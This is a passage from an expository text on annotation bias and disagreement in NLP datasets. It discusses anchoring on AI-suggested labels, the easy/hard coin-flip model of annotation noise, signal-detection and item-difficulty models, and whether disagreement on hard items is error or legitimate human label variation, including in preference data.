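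Averaging did little to remove the bias in the translation scores. With 15 workers per translation the gap was still 0.12, because everyone had seen the items in the same order, so the previous item had raised or lowered the scores of the same translations each time. If each worker sees the items in a separate random order, the influence of the previous item becomes random noise that averaging can reduce. Shuffling does not remove a preference like Joel's, which depends on the content of the review.

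*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical construction in research papers, followed this advice. Each annotator saw uses of the construction in a different random order and judged whether they were annoying. The researchers also hid repeats of 40 items from early in each batch among the later ones, to measure whether a person's standards had drifted. In a smaller comparison set with ten hidden repeats, the one annotator who had finished gave every repeat the same label as the first time, but ten items are too few to rule out drift.

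### Anchoring on suggested labels

Many projects now show annotators a label suggested by an AI model and ask them to accept or correct it. People tend to stay close to a first suggestion, which psychologists call anchoring. The annotators' preference for certain labels then comes from the model, and everyone who sees its suggestions may share it.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment that measured this with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. When people worked without suggestions, majorities chose 40% of the labels that the language model GPT-4 had proposed. When people saw the proposals, majorities chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. The theme "basing decisions on data" rose from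 4 quotes to 19, enough to change a researcher's conclusions about why people got vaccinated.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, was 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. The inflation resembles the one in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, except that here the annotators had picked up the classifier's labelling tendencies. Many themes were open to interpretation, so some of the added labels may have been reasonable and missed by the unassisted workers. Even so, labels that a model has influenced cannot independently test it.

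Some people accept AI suggestions more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Fewer than half of the participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Among those who had, people with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, and attitude predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how people treated the next seven. This is evidence against the idea that annotators quickly form a lasting impression of a system's reliability.

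The type of error also mattered a great deal. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only if they understood the reporting rules. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot separate anchoring from the difficulty of the rules. On one table the suggestion was correct but hard to verify, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly. Anchoring cannot explain that result, because blindly accepting the suggestion would have given the right answer.

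Suggestions can also improve labels. In the street-scene experiment by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, the model's boxes overlapped with the reference boxes by 86.9% on average, and participants improved on this by about 1.4 percentage points even without the coloured cues. Annotators can see a misplaced edge in the picture, but nothing in a quote about vaccination shows that a suggested theme is wrong. One way to keep some of the benefit is to delay the suggestion. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers' attributes from text, revealed the model's labels only after annotators had judged the text themselves. The model then helped find cases people had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian.

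### Two groups of annotators

Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, looked for groups of annotators who share a point of view, whereas the examples so far concern either one person's habits or an influence on everyone. Ten people independently judged whether each of 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration was racist. The number of comments each person labelled racist ranged from 379 to 1,575. All ten agreed that 5.2% of the comments were racist and that 23.8% were not, and alpha was 0.389.

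These totals could reflect nothing more than stricter and more lenient standards. To check, the researchers modelled the probability that annotator j calls comment i racist as

Φ(λⱼθᵢ − γⱼ)

Here Φ converts a score into a probability, θᵢ is the comment's severity, λⱼ is the annotator's sensitivity to severity, and γⱼ is the annotator's threshold. For a comment of average severity (θᵢ = 0), the annotator with the highest threshold would say "racist" about 2% of the time and the one with the lowest about 55%. Differences in threshold matter less for extreme comments, on which both would usually agree.

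The annotators differed in more than their thresholds and sensitivities, so a single severity scale was not enough. The model sorted them into a group of six and a group of four, each with its own scale. The two scales had a correlation of 0.60, so the groups ranked many comments similarly but differed on a substantial minority. The comments that divided the groups contained more words related to politics. Comments that both groups considered racist contained more insults and stereotypes, and those that neither group considered racist read more like news reports.

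The evidence about political language comes from word clouds, which show distinctive words but do not test whether politics caused the split. The annotators also had similar social backgrounds and little training, and the model treated all their judgements as genuine. Ten other people might divide differently. Cucco and colleagues treat the two scales as perspectives and do not call either group mistaken.

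If the pattern holds, these annotators' preferences affect some items more than others. One group may be more likely than another to see racism in a political comment, but no more likely to see it in an insult. Dawid and Skene's method would average over this difference, because it gives each annotator one error rate for all the comments in a class.

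## The view that mistakes gather on hard cases

An annotator's preference need not affect every label. Joel may lean towards "complaint", but everyone would give that label to "Cold soup, rude waiter, never again" anyway. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov distinguish two possibilities. Bias could make the favoured category more likely on every item, or it could matter only when an item is hard to decide. The easy/hard model that Beigman Klebanov and Beigman proposed in 2009 starts from the second possibility.

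### A coin for each annotator

In the model, all annotators agree on easy items. On a hard item, each annotator in effect flips a coin, independently of the others. The coins can be weighted differently, so Marta's might come up "complaint" 60% of the time and Joel's 80%. Chance and personal preference therefore both affect the labels, but only on hard items.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman consider coin flips a reasonable first approximation of how annotators label hard cases. They base this on a metaphor study in which annotators looked at their own labels again after four to eight weeks and rejected some of them, apparently because they settled the same doubt differently the second time.

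A disagreement proves that an item is hard, because in this model nobody disagrees about easy ones. An agreement proves nothing, because two coins can land the same way. If a and b are the probabilities that the two coins come up "complaint", the chance of agreement on a hard item is

p = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For Marta and Joel this is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, so on average more than half of the hard reviews would pass as easy. With two fair coins, half would.

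### How many hard items pass as easy

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items, each flipping a fair coin on the hard ones, and disagree on 100. They would disagree on about half of the hard items, so there are probably about 200 hard items, and the other 100 are among the 900 items they agreed on. Annotation noise, the share of hard cases among the agreed items, is then about 11%.

It could be higher if the coins happened to match unusually often. With h hard items, the probability of exactly d disagreements is

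P(d | h) = C(h, d) × (1 − p)^d × p^(h − d)

where C(h, d) is the number of ways to choose d items from h. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman start by treating every possible number of hard items as equally likely, then use this formula to work out how plausible each number is once they know d. For 100 disagreements, they find that as many as 125 of the agreed items could be hard, and give 13.8% as the upper bound on annotation noise at 95% confidence. Yet these data reach the usual kappa threshold of 0.8.

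They also apply the method to a 1998 experiment by Poesio and Vieira, in which two people classified 992 phrases such as "the house" by whether they were connected to something already mentioned in the text. The annotators disagreed on 121 phrases, which gives a bound of 15%. For 95% confidence that at least 95% of the agreed items are easy, two annotators labelling 1,000 items could disagree on at most 33, equivalent to a kappa of 0.93.

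A hard item is less likely to pass when there are more annotators, because all their coin flips have to match. The table shows three cases with 1,000 items and fair coins.

| Annotators | Chance that all agree on a hard item | Items on which all agree | Hard items probably among them | Upper bound on annotation noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 900 | 100 (11%) | 13.8% |
| 3 | 25% | 850 | 50 (6%) | 7.7% |
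| 5 | 6.25% | 660 | 23 (3.5%) | 5% |

The first two rows describe the same data, with 800 easy items and 200 hard ones. The third describes a much harder dataset, with about 363 hard items. Its kappa would probably be about 0.64, below the 0.67 that many computational linguists then required, yet the items its annotators agreed on are the cleanest of the three. A project that discarded the whole dataset because of its kappa would lose 660 items with mostly reliable labels.

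Annotation noise differs from the error rate because a hard item can get the right label by luck. If every hard item has a true label and the coins are fair, about half of the agreed hard items will be labelled correctly. The 125 hard items in the worst case for two annotators would then include about 62 label errors, or 7% of the agreed items.

Hard cases can still distort a comparison between classifiers. Suppose two classifiers are tested on 900 items, do equally well on the easy ones and guess on the 125 hard ones. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that their scores could differ by up to 35 items, or 3.9%, by chance. This figure comes from an inequality that holds for any distribution. The usual normal approximation, which they mention as an alternative for large numbers, gives about 16 items. They recommend testing only on items the annotators agreed on and reporting the estimated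 noise, so that readers can discount differences of this size. Hard items in the training data cause a separate problem, hard case bias.

### Kappa as the share of easy items

The model also gives kappa a simple interpretation. Let e be the number of easy items, h the number of hard ones, and q the chance that two annotators agree on a hard item. They agree on all the easy items and on a share q of the hard ones, so observed agreement is (e + qh) / (e + h). If chance agreement, as kappa measures it, is also q, then

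κ = [(e + qh) / (e + h) − q] / (1 − q) = e / (e + h)

A kappa of 0.8 therefore means that about 80% of the items are easy. This holds only if all annotators have the same coin and the categories are equally common among easy and hard items. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite simulations by Mikel Aickin (1990) in which kappa came close to the true share when the categories were equally common, but tended to underestimate it otherwise.

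For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 reviews are easy and only 5% of those are complaints, while two annotators label the 200 hard ones as if by coin flip. They will agree on about 900 reviews, and each will label about 14% of the reviews as complaints. Chance agreement is 0.14 × 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.76, and kappa is 0.58, although 80% of the reviews are easy.

Shared preferences are a greater problem for the noise bound. If both coins come up "not a complaint" 90% of the time, the annotators agree on 82% of hard reviews. With 100 disagreements, there would then be about 556 hard reviews. About 456 of these would be among the 900 reviews the annotators agreed on, so just over half of the data that looks reliable would be hard.

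Beigman Klebanov and Beigman estimate each annotator's coin from the labels that person gave to the disputed items. With two annotators, this method can't detect a shared leaning. In every dispute, one annotator has chosen "complaint" and the other has not, and if their coins are identical, each is equally likely to have chosen it. Both coins will therefore look fair, and the calculated bound will still be about 14%. Kappa would be more accurate if the easy reviews had the same 90:10 split, because it would equal the true share of easy items, 0.44.

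### Why a constant preference shows near the boundary

The model assumes that preferences matter only on hard items. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe judgements made under uncertainty, explains why this might be roughly true even if a person's preference never changes. Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, apply the theory to annotators. In its simplest form, each item has a strength x, which measures how far it lies to one side of the category boundary. An annotator perceives this strength with some random noise, and says "yes" if the result is above a personal threshold τ:

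P(yes) = Φ((x − τ) / σ)

As before, Φ converts a score into a probability. The noise level σ is smaller for more skilled annotators, and a biased annotator has a threshold that is too high or too low.

Suppose Joel's threshold for "complaint" is 0, Marta's is 0.5, and both have a noise of 1.

| Strength of the review | Joel says "complaint" | Marta says "complaint" | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
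| 3 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.8% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 84% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 40% | 52% |

The gap between their thresholds is the same in every row, but it barely affects how they label the strongest review. On the weakest, Joel and Marta label almost at random, with one saying "complaint" 60% of the time and the other 40%. The middle row fits neither of the model's two types, because both annotators usually say "complaint" but they disagree on one such review in five.

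Annotators can also disagree about an item when each is sure of the answer. If Joel and Marta each had a noise of only 0.1, Joel would call the weakest review a complaint 99.4% of the time and Marta 0.6% of the time. Each would almost always give the same answer on a second look, so their disagreement would not be a sign of unreliable labelling or "coin-flipping".

Welinder and colleagues tested their method on 180 ellipses at different angles. They asked 20 crowdworkers to judge whether each one was more vertical than horizontal, which is impossible at exactly 45 degrees and gets easier further from that angle. The method accurately estimated each ellipse's difficulty from the workers' labels alone. They also found that workers differed both in their thresholds and in how reliably they could tell the two kinds apart.

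Thresholds may change as items get harder. In *Hip fracture or not?*, when fractures were common, people looking for them in medical images used a stricter criterion on difficult images than on easy ones. But a fixed threshold could produce the same result. Researchers usually measure the criterion from the midpoint between healthy images and images with fractures. If the difficult fractures are simply fainter, that midpoint moves towards the healthy images, and the same threshold looks stricter.

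### What happens while an annotator decides

Signal detection theory treats a judgement as a single impression, whereas evidence-accumulation models describe how it develops over time. In these models, a person keeps a noisy running total of the evidence and answers when it reaches an upper limit for one option or a lower limit for the other. The weaker the evidence, the more slowly the total moves towards the correct limit, and the more opportunity the noise has to carry it to the wrong one.

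According to *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*, the model's noise includes momentary fluctuations in attention. A small fluctuation is more likely to change the answer when the evidence is weak, so inattention and difficulty can combine to cause an error.

One way to represent a preference is to start the total closer to one limit. Suppose Joel starts a fifth of the way towards "complaint" and Marta a fifth of the way towards "not a complaint". If a review contains no evidence either way, Joel will call it a complaint 60% of the time and Marta 40%. With strong evidence of a complaint (a drift of 3, with limits at 1 and −1 and a noise of 1), Joel will call it a complaint 99.9% of the time and Marta 99.2%. The pattern is almost the same as in the signal-detection example.

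Hanks, Mazurek and colleagues (2011), in *Elapsed Decision Time Affects the Weighting of Prior Probability*, found evidence that a preference for the more likely answer can grow during a decision. Two people and four monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The motion's strength varied between trials. In some blocks one direction was correct 80% of the time, and participants chose that direction more often. A model in which this expectation gained influence as the decision went on fitted their choices and response times better than one in which it gave a fixed advantage from the start. The researchers argue that a slow decision usually means the evidence is weak, so it makes sense to rely more on what is usually true.

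Other experiments point to different mechanisms. Diaz, Pisauro and colleagues (2024), in *Prior probability biases perceptual choices by modulating the accumulation rate*, recorded the brain activity of 16 people sorting noisy pictures into faces and cars. They found that telling people which category was more likely mainly changed how fast evidence built up, not the starting point. Dekel and Sagi (2020), in *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination*, found that several biases, including those from learned expectations, were much smaller in slower answers. They suggest that accumulating noise gradually outweighs the initial preference.

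These accounts disagree about how a preference's effect changes over time, so annotators' slow answers are not necessarily the most biased. Whether a preference shifts the starting point or the rate, it changes the answer most often when the evidence is weak. The comparison with annotation is indirect, because expecting a common answer is different from Joel's habit of treating any mention of prices as a complaint, which may change what he counts as evidence.

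### Ability and difficulty together

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman acknowledge that there may be more than one degree of hardness. GLAD, a model that Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, developed for labelling images, gives each item its own difficulty and each annotator an ability. The chance of a correct label is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's ability and 1/β is the item's difficulty, so a larger β means an easier item.

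| Item | Annotator with ability 1 | Annotator with ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (β = 2) | 88% | 99.8% |
| Medium (β = 1) | 73% | 95% |
| Very hard (β = 0.1) | 52% | 57% |

Ability matters most in the middle of this range. On very hard items, even a good annotator is close to guessing. An annotator with an ability of zero guesses on everything, and one with a negative ability tends to give the opposite of the right answer, perhaps because they misunderstood the instructions.

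The formula resembles those used in educational testing, where examiners estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same answers. Unlike examiners, GLAD has no answer key, so it also has to estimate the correct labels. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it alternates between estimating the labels and estimating everything else.

Whitehill and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation with 50 annotators and 1,000 images, half of them hard. Everyone labelled the easy images correctly. On the hard ones, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the final labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but this must be reversed, because majority voting would have made almost no errors if most annotators were good. The simulation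 therefore shows that modelling difficulty helps when a few skilled annotators are outnumbered on hard items.

They also asked 20 crowdworkers to tell smiles of enjoyment from social smiles in 160 photographs, a distinction that depends on a muscle around the eyes. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, while majority voting's matched on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. The gain could have come from giving better annotators more weight rather than from modelling difficulty. Paun and colleagues found that a different model, which included item difficulty but not annotator differences, did no better than majority voting on sentence pairs.

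GLAD also can't represent a preference like Joel's, because it gives an annotator the same chance of labelling a complaint correctly as an equally difficult review that isn't one. If an annotator's ability is positive, the chance of a correct label never falls below one half, however hard the item is. But the review with piled-up negatives could mislead 70% of competent readers, and GLAD would then tend to treat the wrong label as the true one.

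### Items that are hard for some people only

Giving each item a single difficulty score means assuming that what is hard for one annotator is hard for all. Welinder and colleagues created a case where this was false. They showed annotators pictures of invented creatures and told some to sort them by height and others by colour. A creature of typical colour but middling height was easy for the colour group but hard for the height group. Their full model, which allows items to vary in several ways at once, separated the two groups using only the labels.

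Annotators also interpreted the task differently when they all had the same instructions. Welinder and colleagues showed each of 240 photographs to 40 crowdworkers and asked whether it contained a duck. One group accepted only ducks, another also accepted grebes, and a third accepted ducks, grebes and geese. Majority voting was right on 68.3% of the photographs, GLAD on 60.4%, and Welinder and colleagues' model on 75.4%. GLAD probably did worse than majority voting because it could not represent these different ideas of what a duck is.

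The third group is a problem for the hard-case view. A sharp photograph of a Canada goose is easy to label for anyone who knows what a duck is, but someone who thinks geese are ducks will mislabel it confidently and repeatedly. The photographs counted as hard because annotators disagreed about them, but many of the errors came from misunderstanding the category, which better instructions might have corrected.

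### Errors on easy items

The model's other simplification is that nobody makes errors on easy items. Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018) provide some support for this in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*. They asked 37 students and 19 pathologists to identify blast cells, which are associated with acute leukaemia, in images of white blood cells. Three experts had rated each image beforehand for its resemblance to a textbook blast cell. When the instructions stressed accuracy and allowed five seconds per image, the pathologists made almost no errors on the easy images, too few for the researchers to fit an accumulation model.

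The pathologists had only one second per image, and they made enough errors on easy images for the researchers to include those errors in the model. Easy items may therefore be nearly free of error only when annotators are skilled and unhurried. The researchers also left out images with middling ratings, which made the contrast between easy and hard sharper than in an ordinary dataset. They excluded another 207 of the original 840 images because the experts disagreed about the cell type, and those may have been the hardest of all.

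Errors on easy items were much more common in *Expertise Related Changes in Resting‐State Functional Connectivity Patterns* (2026), where gastroenterologists and second-year medical students diagnosed clinical cases. Together they correctly diagnosed 77% of easy cases and 61% of hard ones. At those rates, 37% of the errors in a set with equal numbers of easy and hard cases would be on easy ones. Many of these errors may reflect the students' lack of knowledge, but annotation projects also use people with little training.

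Attention slips affect the coin-flip model more as the number of annotators grows. If each annotator slips independently on 1% of the 800 easy items, two annotators will disagree on about 16 of them, five on about 39, and fifty on about 316. The model will count all of these items as hard. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman accept that a project with many annotators would need a version of the model that allows random errors on easy items.

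## The view that much disagreement on hard cases is not error

Two annotators who choose different labels for a hard item may both have thought carefully and had good reasons. On the fourth view, such disagreement is human label variation, and counting one of the labels as an error makes hard items look more error-prone than they are. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, by contrast, compare a label on a hard item to a coin toss.

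### Sixty votes against forty

Suppose 100 careful readers label "I have never had a meal like it" as "praise" or "complaint", and 60 choose "complaint". Under majority vote, "complaint" becomes the reference label and the other 40 labels count as errors, although the sentence supports either label and nobody has misread it.

Now suppose 100 people label each of 1,000 reviews. On the 900 clear ones, each person slips 1% of the time. The other 100 are ambiguous and split the readers 60 to 40. The number of errors depends on what counts as one:

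| Rule for counting | Errors on clear reviews | Errors on ambiguous reviews | Share on ambiguous reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the majority label is correct | 900 | 4,000 | 82% |
| Every defensible label is correct | 900 | 0 | 0% |

The first rule concentrates errors on ambiguous reviews by definition. The second also settles the question by definition, because when there are only two categories and both are defensible, no answer can be wrong, even from someone who clicked without reading.

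Asking more people makes the majority label more stable but does not shrink the minority. If only five readers voted on each ambiguous review, the label that 40% of people favour would win about 32% of the time.

### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that "disagreement is not noise but signal". They draw on a project in which crowdworkers and medical experts identified how two terms in a sentence were related. One sentence reported signs of a fibrosis in kidney patients who had received gadolinium agents. Some annotators chose "side effect" and others "cause". The project defined these differently, but most experts could not tell from the sentence which one applied. Aroyo and Welty conclude that the two categories are hard to separate in ordinary language, and a single label per sentence would have hidden this. By contrast, nobody disagreed about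 a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus.

They therefore keep all the votes and calculate how clear each sentence is. For an item with 60 votes for one label and 40 for another, the clarity score is

60 / √(60² + 40²) = 0.83

A sentence scores 1 if all annotators choose the same label and 0.71 if they split evenly between two. Unclear sentences then count for less when the researchers train or test a system.

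The term "human label variation" comes from *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022). Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all hold. In one of the paper's examples, a person asked whether everything is OK replies, "I'm just mad at my agent," which annotators can reasonably take as a yes or a no. Plank still counts attention slips as errors and accepts a single correct label for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird.

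However, Plank's definition also includes variation caused by an annotator's uncertainty. An annotator may be uncertain about the review with piled-up negatives because they failed to work it out. Their label would then be human label variation in Plank's sense, but not in the narrower sense in which each annotator has a valid reason.

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that datasets of human preferences should preserve variation because it reflects the plurality of human values, whether or not it improves a model's accuracy. *Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) also criticise treating disagreement as technical noise. These arguments are partly about whose judgements should shape AI systems. Someone can accept them as a reason to keep minority labels and still think that many of those labels are mistakes.

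### Whether more annotators or more context removes disagreement

If disagreement were only noise around one true answer, more ratings should reveal that answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, using natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text makes another true. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 crowdworkers rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". The middle of the slider meant that the first sentence did not settle whether the second was true.

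The researchers removed 14 workers whose ratings correlated unusually poorly with other people's, and others who had given too few usable ratings. They also rescaled each person's ratings so that a habit of using the ends of the slider would not look like disagreement about the sentences. After these steps, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

They then compared two explanations of the ratings for each pair. In the first, the ratings form a single bell curve around the true answer, and the curve is wider for hard pairs. The second allows several curves, one for each cluster of opinion. Extra curves can always be made to fit the ratings used to draw them, so the researchers held back ten ratings per pair and checked which explanation predicted those better.

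Most pairs had one cluster, but 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra clusters generally helped to predict the held-back ratings. For one such pair, the rating depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Random slips would not produce a second opinion that reappears in the held-back ratings.

A shared misreading could also produce a stable cluster of answers. If 40% of readers lost count of the negatives in "There was not one dish I did not fail to enjoy", another 50 readers would reproduce that cluster. Two clusters on a slider don't always mean two different labels either, since one group may only be more confident than the other. The experiment is strong evidence against purely random error, but weaker evidence that both sides are right.

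Perhaps people disagreed because they had to imagine the missing context. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski built new pairs by replacing one word in a Wikipedia sentence. They showed raters either the two words alone, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph followed by the altered sentence.

| What raters saw | Spread of ratings (variance) | Gain in prediction from allowing several clusters |
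|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

Raters disagreed more when they were given more context. For example, they generally agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, most leaned towards ruling out a picnic, while a smaller group still thought the text left it open. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default meanings for single words but draw different conclusions from longer texts.

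They call this result exploratory because longer texts also demand more effort. Tired or distracted raters would spread the ratings out without forming separate clusters. That could explain the last step in the table, where the spread increased but the gain from clusters barely changed. It explains the step from words to sentences less well, since both rose there.

### One hundred labels per item

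Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected far more labels per item for a dataset called ChaosNLI. Much of ChaosNLI comes from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI, in which annotators say whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, as *SHALA-LLM* (2026) explains, people were asked to write one statement that was definitely true of a picture caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Each statement therefore had an intended label, but readers may not take the statement as its writer intended.

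Nie and colleagues deliberately chose 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the five original labels had matched the majority, so ChaosNLI cannot be used to estimate how common disagreement is. It does show what lies behind a vote of three to two. These four items, paraphrased here, all began with that vote:

| Text | Statement | Original majority | 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone glides under a huge parachute at sunrise | The person is falling to safety | Follows | 50 follows, 50 neither |
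| Men at a bar see a blonde woman with a fabulous figure | The men did not appreciate her figure | Contradicts | 56 contradicts, 44 neither |
| A woman on a bench wears headphones | She is listening to music | Follows | 93 neither, 7 follows |
| Adrin's hands cock a pair of pistols | Adrin is preparing to fire | Neither | 94 follows, 5 neither, 1 contradicts |

The first two items still divide people after 100 votes. On the other two, nearly everyone agrees on a label that the original majority did not choose. A split among five annotators can therefore reflect either real ambiguity or an unlucky sample of votes. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MNLI items.

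Careless work could also divide the votes, so Nie and colleagues screened their workers. Candidates had to answer five easy questions correctly, and about 40% failed. One in ten of the later items was a hidden check on which at least 95% of earlier annotators had agreed, and anyone whose accuracy on these checks fell below 75% lost access to the task. Average accuracy on the checks settled at about 92%.

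Even screened workers thus gave the wrong answer about 8% of the time on clear items. At that rate, 100 votes on a clear item would include about eight wrong ones, enough to account for the seven people who thought the woman with headphones must be listening to music. That error rate cannot account for a 50-50 split unless people make many more errors on hard items than on clear ones, as the hard-case view proposes.

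The researchers also gave 200 items from each collection to 100 people who had not labelled them before. The two groups' vote proportions differed by only 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Their majority labels matched on 94% of SNLI items and 86% of MNLI items. The proportions are therefore stable for a given item and population of workers. As with Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's clusters, this stability rules out chance as the explanation, but many people could still share the same misreading.

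### Disagreement about which answer is better

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets of these judgements. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, or about 31% of the two combined. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone had only a slight preference or none. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

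To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 of the disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of cause. Three of them then independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each. Their own agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair could have several causes, and the most common included these:

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
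|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from personal preferences, not annotator error. Xu and colleagues cite the study as showing that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are "pure annotation error". But the last row refers to mistakes by the AI, such as invented facts or garbled text. Annotators may disagree about a flawed response because one of them made an error and missed the flaw, or because they differ over how much it matters, which is not an error.

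None of the ten categories covers annotators who click the wrong button or skim a response. If someone made such a mistake on a pair with one long and one short response, the researchers would probably have attributed the disagreement to length, because they inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the annotators for their reasons. The study shows that plausible reasons for disagreement are easy to find, but it does not measure how often annotators made mistakes, and the figure of 25% is not an upper limit on that rate.

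### Judgements without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotators have no preference to report. This is an objection to the idea that preference labels cannot be wrong. Preferences seem to be the clearest case of such labels, since the annotator is the authority on them. The paper cites 1964 research in which Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Annotators who must rate two routine greetings may do the same.

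Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random inconsistency should have largely averaged out, but this inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction. The change does not show which majority was right, and people who find a question difficult may be inconsistent about it for good reasons.

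Two annotators may each answer consistently and still disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and the other to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues would treat this as a fault in the instructions. Revising the question could remove the disagreement without changing anybody's values.

Tolerating variation can therefore hide careless work. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) observes that research on label variation rarely deals with annotation quality. Aroyo and Welty do deal with it, by looking for workers who regularly disagree with the crowd and with every other individual. They first set aside the least clear sentences, so that nobody is marked down for getting a batch with many of them, and report that their measures are over 90% effective at identifying poor workers. However, a careful worker with an unusual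 view could look careless by these measures. Attention checks have a similar weakness, because genuine annotators sometimes fail them for innocent reasons.

### Hard items with a right answer

If 60 of 100 radiologists call a scan clear and a biopsy then finds cancer, those 60 were wrong, even if each had a sensible reason. Using the majority vote as the correct label would count the other 40 as wrong, although they were right.

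Cases like this are a serious problem for the strongest version of Aroyo and Welty's view, that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. Their evidence better supports a narrower claim about what sentences express. For example, their medical experts marked a sentence about haemophilia and a related joint disease as stating that one causes the other, because they knew this to be true. Crowdworkers generally did not, because the sentence mentioned only a "relationship". The experts were right about the medicine, but the crowd was closer to what the sentence said. The reference label therefore depends on whether the project is meant to record medical facts or what sentences state.

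Disagreement alone cannot show whether an item has a right answer. Gruber and colleagues point out that researchers reason in a circle when they treat varied labels as evidence that a task is subjective, then use its subjectivity to justify treating the variation as legitimate. Researchers need other evidence, such as a biopsy, annotators' explanations, or their judgement on a second look. VariErr, a method for separating errors from variation, uses the last two.

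### Labels the guidelines do not settle

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman take a middle position. They argue that because current theory cannot settle a hard case in linguistics, neither side of a dispute has made a demonstrable error. They would leave such items out of tests until a better theory settles them, but continue to study them because they show where the theory needs work. They contrast linguistics with medical diagnosis, though they acknowledge that doctors only partly understand some conditions, such as autism.

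The same reasoning applies to guidelines. Until the café owner decides whether suggestions count as complaints, neither label for "Try oat milk!" is an error. If the owner decides that they do, "not a complaint" becomes an error, even though the review and its readers have not changed.

Aroyo and Welty warn that a rule can also produce agreement on a bad label. A sentence in one project said that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". The guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations were static, so the prescribed label located her in the capital she had left. Annotators who followed the rule would all agree on that label, and anyone who labelled the sentence according to its meaning would be marked wrong.

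Plank objects to leaving hard cases out because this wastes data and, according to earlier research, can make a trained model worse. In the example of 1,000 reviews, leaving them out would also turn 4,000 of the 4,900 recorded errors into undecided labels, and the remaining 900 would all be slips on clear reviews.

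## Errors judged by consensus and errors judged by the annotator's own second look

Researchers can include hard cases by asking annotators whether they stand by their labels. They then judge errors against the annotator's second look instead of the consensus.

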